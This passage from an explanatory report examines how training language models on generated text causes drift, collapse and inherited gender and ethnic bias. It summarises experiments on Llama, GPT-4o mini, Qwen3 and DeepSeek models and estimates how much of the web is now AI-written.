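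Wang and colleagues also argue that drift and collapse have different causes inside the network. For each of 9,216 neurons, they tested whether changes in its weights from one generation to the next went along with changes in political share or in text quality. They found 3,243 neurons linked to politics and 1,033 linked to quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the 363 or so expected by chance if the groups were unrelated.

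That agrees with the researchers' claim, but these are correlations, and the team didn't alter any neurons to see the effect. The same test on activations linked 3,062 neurons to politics and only 2 to quality. At the 5% threshold they used, chance should have produced about 460 for each, so a count of 2 suggests the test doesn't work as intended on this data.

Their simulation is more useful. They repeatedly fitted a curve to 100,000 numbers drawn from the previous curve, enough to make chance negligible. With ordinary fitting, the curve stayed where it was for ten rounds. It drifted only when they gave extra weight to numbers that were already likely under the previous curve. As in the cooking example, feedback compounds a distortion that each round of training adds, but doesn't create the distortion itself.

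### Mixing human and generated examples

Developers rarely train a model only on its own output and more often add generated examples to human ones during fine-tuning. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on data in which 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the examples were its own text. The gender tests used 3,600 examples and the cultural tests used 2,833. The model generated its text from six kinds of prompt that introduced gender, age, culture or names, such as a request to describe the better of two dentists. For gender, it also generated text from a neutral prompt.

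They then tried the models on ten tasks, and the results went in several directions:

| Task | Effect of adding generated text |
| --- | --- |
| Naming the profession in a biography | More accurate for men, less accurate for women |
| Recommending a salary | Higher for both, with a larger rise for men |
| Choosing whom to hire | More candidates with Spanish names, fewer with Arabic names |
| Detecting spam, hate speech and offensive language | Usually better with 10 or 20% generated text |
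| Detecting misogyny, homophobia and other bias | Worse, and more so with more generated text |
| Writing stories about named characters | More negative adjectives for Arabic names at 20 and 50%, fewer for Spanish names |

The first result narrowed the accuracy gap, because the models were more accurate on women's biographies throughout, though Li and colleagues describe it as harm to a minority group.

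The salary result is harder to explain as a skew copied from the generated text. When the prompt didn't mention gender, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in every profession tested except architecture. But training on biographies that were mostly about women raised men's recommended salaries more than women's. The number of men and women in a training set doesn't determine every kind of gender bias in the output.

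A further test repeated the process for five rounds, with models generating half of the training text in each round. The gap in recommended salaries widened, though salaries of over $100,000 changed by no more than a few thousand dollars. The share of Arabic candidates fell steadily, and accuracy on biographies declined for both men and women.

The effect differed in other models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 89,600 biographies, half of them generated. The model already recommended hiring mostly women, and the generated text raised their share further. But it also narrowed a salary gap that had favoured men, by raising the salaries recommended for women and lowering those for men. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters shifted in favour of men in both hiring and salaries, and the salary gap generally widened with model size. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model shifted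 in favour of women in both.

All of these comparisons use the same model fine-tuned only on human examples as the baseline. They show that generated text can change a model's biases, but not whether the model's output was more skewed than its training text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) addresses a related difficulty by training one series of models on biographies written by earlier models and another repeatedly on the same human biographies. A change caused by repeated training alone would appear in both series.

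### How much of the web models now write

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four pages open to web crawlers contained AI-generated text in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9 to 24.4%. This share includes pages where AI only edited the text, and it is growing faster each year.

If a quarter of all new training text came from models and the rest from people, Taori and Hashimoto's fraction would be 4/3, so feedback could add at most a third to the error of a single round. The share of women was 8.5 points lower in the output of OLMo 7B's base model than in its corpus, and that difference could grow to about 11 points. This estimate is rough, because a share of pages isn't a share of text and developers filter what they collect. If half of new training text came from models, the difference could reach 17 points at most.

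The calculation also assumes that the model being trained wrote the model-generated text in its training data, but most such text on the web probably comes from post-trained assistants. For computing and mathematics jobs, a corpus with three parts human text like Dolma (18% women) and one part text by OLMo 7B Instruct (about 65%) would have about 30% women. That would weaken the original male skew, and a base model that reproduced this corpus would inherit part of the effect of another model's post-training. For political text, the same process could strengthen a skew, because the example answers used to tune OLMo 3 lean further left than its pretraining text. People also choose which outputs to post, which Taori and Hashimoto list among the things their model leaves out.
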